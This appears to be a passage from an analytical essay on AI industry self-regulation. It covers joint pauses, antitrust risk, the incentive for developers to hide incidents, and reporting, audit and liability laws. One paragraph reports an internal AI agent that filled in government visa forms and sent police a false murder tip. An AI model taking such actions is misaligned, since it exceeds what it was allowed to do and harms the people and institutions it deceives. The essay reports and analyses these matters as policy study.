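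So either Anthropic expected other returns or it cared about more than profit. Better security protects its own models from theft, and better alignment makes them more useful. The company was preparing to sell shares and had just faced the public statement about its record, so a reputation for caution was more valuable than usual. A training delay may also reduce its lead by less than six weeks if engineers can spend the time on work they would have had to do anyway. Amodei's explanation, that the frontier is moving too fast for safety, is consistent with what the company has long said. Nobody outside the company can measure how much each reason contributed.

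Anthropic may have hoped that others would follow its example, as Amodei believes they often do with responsible practices. A unilateral delay can raise rivals' trust a little by showing that at least one firm will give something up. But Anthropic's delay gave rivals little reason to slow down too, because it didn't depend on their doing so. An offer to delay if the others did the same, with outside evaluators to confirm that they had, would be a much clearer sign that developers were acting on a common interest, but neither company's delay took that form.

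## When the industry's common interest is not the public's

An offer to slow down together would show that developers had a common interest, but the public might not share it. Rival firms can all gain from having fewer incidents, which is plainly good for everyone else too. But they can also all gain from the public learning of fewer incidents, from lighter regulation and from having fewer competitors, which are not plainly good for everyone else.

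Concealment leaves the harm in place and stops people from protecting themselves. Lighter regulation can benefit the public if the rules were badly designed. Having fewer competitors could make a race less dangerous, since companies in Gan's model use less of their computing for capability research when there are fewer of them. But customers would have less choice, and a few executives would have more power over a technology that affects everyone.

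### How one rule can serve several interests

Suppose the largest developers agree not to release a model until an accredited auditor has tested it. Testing costs $20 million per model, and the auditor gives its report only to the developer.

| What the firms gain | Why the rule provides it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer incidents | The auditor finds flaws before release | Less harm |
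| Fewer known incidents | The report is confidential | Less warning |
| Lighter regulation | Lawmakers think the industry has solved the problem | A loss, if the law would have worked better |
| Fewer competitors | Start-ups can't pay $20 million | Less choice, perhaps a slower race |

One executive could support this rule purely for safety, while a more cynical colleague could support it for the other three reasons. Changing the terms would help to distinguish these motives. A firm that mainly wanted fewer incidents would still have a reason to accept the rule if the auditor published its main findings, start-ups paid less and lawmakers passed their law anyway.

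Some harms give firms no common interest in prevention. Suppose every developer's chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in a less common language. The users have nothing better to compare it with, no journalist investigates, and no firm loses a sale. Because the harm doesn't lower any firm's payoff, the firms might never fix it, even if they trusted each other completely.

### When hiding an incident is cheaper than preventing it

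Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of an incident. If people found out, the incident would cost the developer 100 and each of its three rivals 25. It would also cost outsiders 300, whether or not anyone found out. The developer can pay 4 to halve the chance of an incident, or 1 to halve the chance that people find out about it.

| | Cost | Saves the developer | Saves each rival | Saves outsiders |
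|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 15 |
| Concealment | 1 | 5 | 1.25 | 0 |

Hiding half of its incidents saves the developer as much as preventing half, at a quarter of the cost. Once half of all incidents stay hidden, halving their number saves the developer only 2.5, less than the 4 it costs, so the developer hides incidents and stops preventing them. Its rivals have no reason to object, because each saves 1.25 whether the developer prevents incidents or hides them. A strong shared upside can therefore lead developers to keep quiet about incidents together.

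A developer can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications on State Department forms and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither did much damage, because the applications were incomplete and the police filter marked the tip as spam. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that Anthropic told the governments involved months after the events, apparently because it had only just found them in old logs.

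Anthropic found the incidents by searching, and nothing in that account suggests that it hid them. But a company that must report whatever it finds has less reason to search. The White House responded by ordering frontier developers to disclose any rogue AI incidents they knew of, which Kahn calls the closest the administration had come to a mandate. Because the order covers only known incidents, the company that checks its logs least can comply most easily. A duty to keep and review logs would remove that advantage.

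### Which agreements break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits those that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, as illegal in themselves, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of two developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price. Such an agreement would probably be illegal even if they spent all the extra money on safety research.

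Agreements to test each other's models or warn each other of jailbreaks don't obviously fall into any of these categories, but an agreement to pause does, because it limits what the companies develop and sell. The risk depends on the agreement's design, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

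| How the pause comes about | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each firm decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each firm signs a contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, because one firm's failed test still stops its rivals |
| The firms sign a contract with each other | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
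| A law requires the pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead points out that commitments, notification, monitoring and penalties for defectors would make a pause work, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that the companies had made an agreement.

Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and could owe three times the damage if it lost.

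The courts have good reason to be strict, because firms can gain from slowing down even if nothing becomes safer. Suppose two developers each spend 10 on a new model every six months, mostly to win customers from each other. If both agreed to release one model a year instead, each would save 10 a year and customers would wait longer for improvements. In the payoff table, that saving raises *a* just as a drop in incidents would. Firms' enthusiasm for a joint slowdown is therefore poor evidence that they want it for safety.

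### How much the law really prevents

People disagree about how much antitrust law holds back safety work. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) attributes much of companies' caution about this work to the law. In late 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can still ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify adversarial distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it.

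The article was written by people who helped develop a bill that would relax the law, and it concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The OpenAI and Anthropic tests of 2025 support his view, at least for work that doesn't delay anyone's product. A company that doesn't want to cooperate can also use its lawyers' advice as an excuse.

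### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in northern California on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

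The plaintiffs complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also cite the July statement by AI company employees as an early sign of coordination.

Their main difficulty may be proving an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat competitors as conspirators just for watching and matching each other. Public replies to an essay are more explicit than such matching, but none of the four companies appears to have promised a particular delay. Anthropic later said it had delayed pretraining without any such promise from a rival. No court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December 2026.

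Whatever its merits, the suit creates a problem for safety norms. A company builds trust by saying publicly which steps it would take if its rivals took them too, and a plaintiff can cite that statement as an invitation to collude. Companies that fear this may say less, which makes cooperation harder even if no court rules against them.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. In his essay, he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Both can be right, because companies can already do a good deal of testing and reporting, while a joint delay is legally much riskier.

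AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

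A firm that asks for both a law and an exemption allowing an enforceable agreement may be sincere. It may be willing to be careful if it can rely on its rivals, and either measure would give it that assurance. But a firm that wants to keep out start-ups could make the same two requests, so examining the exemption's terms is more useful than guessing at motives.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would protect cooperation on six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, serious threats to infrastructure and loss of control over AI. Companies could share information and even delay a model together, but under fairly strict conditions. They would have to tell the Department of Justice before any joint delay, and prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only to address one of the six risks.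 That last condition may be hard to meet, because a rule that prevents incidents often has commercial benefits too. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warns that industries have a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubts that agencies should weigh safety against competition, because the engineers' case may forbid it and the agencies lack the expertise. At least one would accept an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated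 without clear rules.

Guidance is easier to correct than a law, but it protects companies less. Federal agencies can say whom they intend to sue, but they can't stop customers or state governments from suing. The September plaintiffs were customers, so a favorable letter from the Department of Justice would not have prevented their suit. Guidance is probably enough for sharing warnings and running joint tests. If the public wants companies to be able to agree on a long delay, Congress will probably have to pass a law allowing it.

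### Whether companies should write their own rules

Several prominent critics reject self-regulation even where it is legal. Stan reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI, and that former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam. The Center for AI Safety's November statement went further in the case of Anthropic.

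Their case doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. A company that writes its own rule can also rewrite it, and has most reason to do so when the rule is about to hurt it. Anthropic probably had a stronger reputation for caution than any of its rivals, yet it withdrew its promise to pause when it judged that keeping it would do little good. If Anthropic couldn't keep such a promise, the public can hardly rely on its rivals to do so. The people most likely to suffer from an accident also have no vote on the rules. A voluntary scheme can make matters worse if lawmakers delay acting because of it, since the public then gets neither a dependable norm nor a law.

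Defenders of self-regulation argue that AI advances faster than governments can regulate it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares governments to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In cybersecurity, US agencies said in April 2014 that companies could share information about threats, and Congress wrote this into law 20 months later, which is quick for legislation. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 32-fold in 20 months, so a rule based on today's models could be obsolete before it took effect.

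Developers also know more than anyone else about how their models fail, and can change a test within days. They operate in many countries, so they can apply one standard across borders while governments are still negotiating. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, but that call alone doesn't get any models inspected. The planned Standards Authority went ahead without federal backing because the government couldn't agree on a plan. If the industry doesn't regulate itself over the next year or two, there may realistically be no regulation at all.

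This is a good argument for starting with voluntary norms, but not for relying on them alone. Amodei, who stresses the argument about speed, also wants the law to require tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that this position would lead critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. The argument from expertise is also weaker for some rules than for others. Lawmakers who don't know which safety test is best can still require companies to report a break-in.

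### Reporting laws and the price of silence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows this reasoning. Developers design and publish their own safety practices, and the state can check what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence for later laws without locking in bad rules too soon. Two contributors to that report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents.

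New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report safety incidents and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Reporting laws reduce the advantage, *c*, of a firm that cuts corners, because it can no longer count on hiding the results. They also help rivals notice a violation sooner, if the state passes on what it learns. How well this works depends on the penalty for silence. Suppose an incident costs a company *L* if people know about it. If the company stays silent, they find out anyway with probability *q*, and it then pays an extra penalty *F*. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

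*F* ≥ *L*(1 − *q*) / *q*

If *L* is $50 million and the chance of discovery is one half, the extra penalty must be at least $50 million. With a penalty of $1 million, reporting is cheaper only if discovery is at least 98% likely, so the New York fine would do little by itself to encourage reporting. The lost trust after a cover-up would add to *F*, and whistleblower protections raise *q*. Many companies will also report simply because the law requires it.

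The revenue threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance, which makes the law less useful to anyone who wants fewer competitors. But it also exempts small companies whose models an attacker can use.

### What audits can add

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Like any inspection, an audit lowers *c* if violators face a penalty. The requirement also raises *b* because it covers a firm's large rivals, so a careful firm loses less business to competitors that would otherwise have skipped the work.

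Audits affect trust only if rivals learn something from them. If an auditor reports that a competitor's safeguards work, a firm has better grounds to keep up its own. A certificate confirming only that the competitor has a written procedure gives much weaker grounds, as the chemical industry's experience suggests. Ziosi's report says California needs more people and organisations that can evaluate AI, and a shortage of evaluators would limit audits in Illinois too. If only a few auditors understand frontier models, they may depend on the same few developers for most of their income.

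### Making the developer pay

Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn compares this to the rule in many places that the owner of a tiger is responsible for anyone it hurts. Strict liability is the most direct way to include harm to outsiders in the payoff table. Suppose a careless firm causes expected harm to outsiders of 4 and a careful one causes 0.5. The next table subtracts each firm's expected liability from its usual payoff.

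| Share of the harm the firm pays for | Both careful (*a*) | Careful alone (*b*) | Careless alone (*c*) | Both careless (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| A quarter | 2.9 | −0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −3 |

If each firm pays for all the harm it does, caution is the better choice whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other. If each pays for only a quarter, carelessness is still better whatever the rival does. In this example, caution is always the better choice only if courts make firms pay for more than 57% of the harm. Courts may not manage that when victims don't know an AI system was involved, or when the damage exceeds the company's assets.

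Kahn also warns that strict liability could discourage open models and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The developer of an open model can't control what users do with it, so it might stop releasing such models rather than pay for every misuse. That could reduce misuse, but it would also remove competitors and make it harder for independent researchers to study AI. A developer that must pay for mistakes law firms make with its chatbot may prefer to sell legal advice itself, so that it can supervise the work.

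Liability also gives companies more reason to hide incidents. If it raises the cost of a known incident from $50 million to $200 million, and a hidden incident still has a 50% chance of being discovered, the extra penalty for hiding it must also rise from $50 million to $200 million to remove the expected financial gain. Strict liability without a strong reporting law could therefore leave the public knowing less. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by lowering damages for companies that report promptly, although too large a discount would weaken the incentive to prevent the harm.

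### When rules support norms and when they replace them

A binding rule supports a voluntary norm when firms already gain from following the norm and mainly lack assurance that others will follow it too. The law can then provide inspections or penalties and leave the technical details to people who can update them quickly. The federal regulator that backed INPO did this for nuclear utilities. A state could require an outside test before a model's release and let an expert body revise the test as models change.

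Such a rule can also weaken the norm it is meant to support. If regulators enforce whatever a company promises in its safety framework, the company has a reason to promise less. Firms may also stop at the legal minimum once everyone has to meet it. A law can limit both effects by setting a minimum for what companies must promise and raising it as the better companies show what is possible.

Where firms have too little common interest in safety, or none, there is no norm for the law to support. The law has to create the duty itself if no firm suffers from the harm, as with the bad medical advice, or if every firm would rather hide incidents than prevent them. It also has to take over when one company can undo everyone else's work by refusing to join, because a voluntary norm can't bind that company.

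Another reason a long pause may need a law is that the companies could break antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to pause. If Congress ordered every American developer to stop at a certain level of danger, none would fall behind its American competitors by obeying, but they could still fall behind developers abroad. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause, which Felstead quotes, include leading developers "in multiple countries" stopping under the same terms, and no single country's law can guarantee that.
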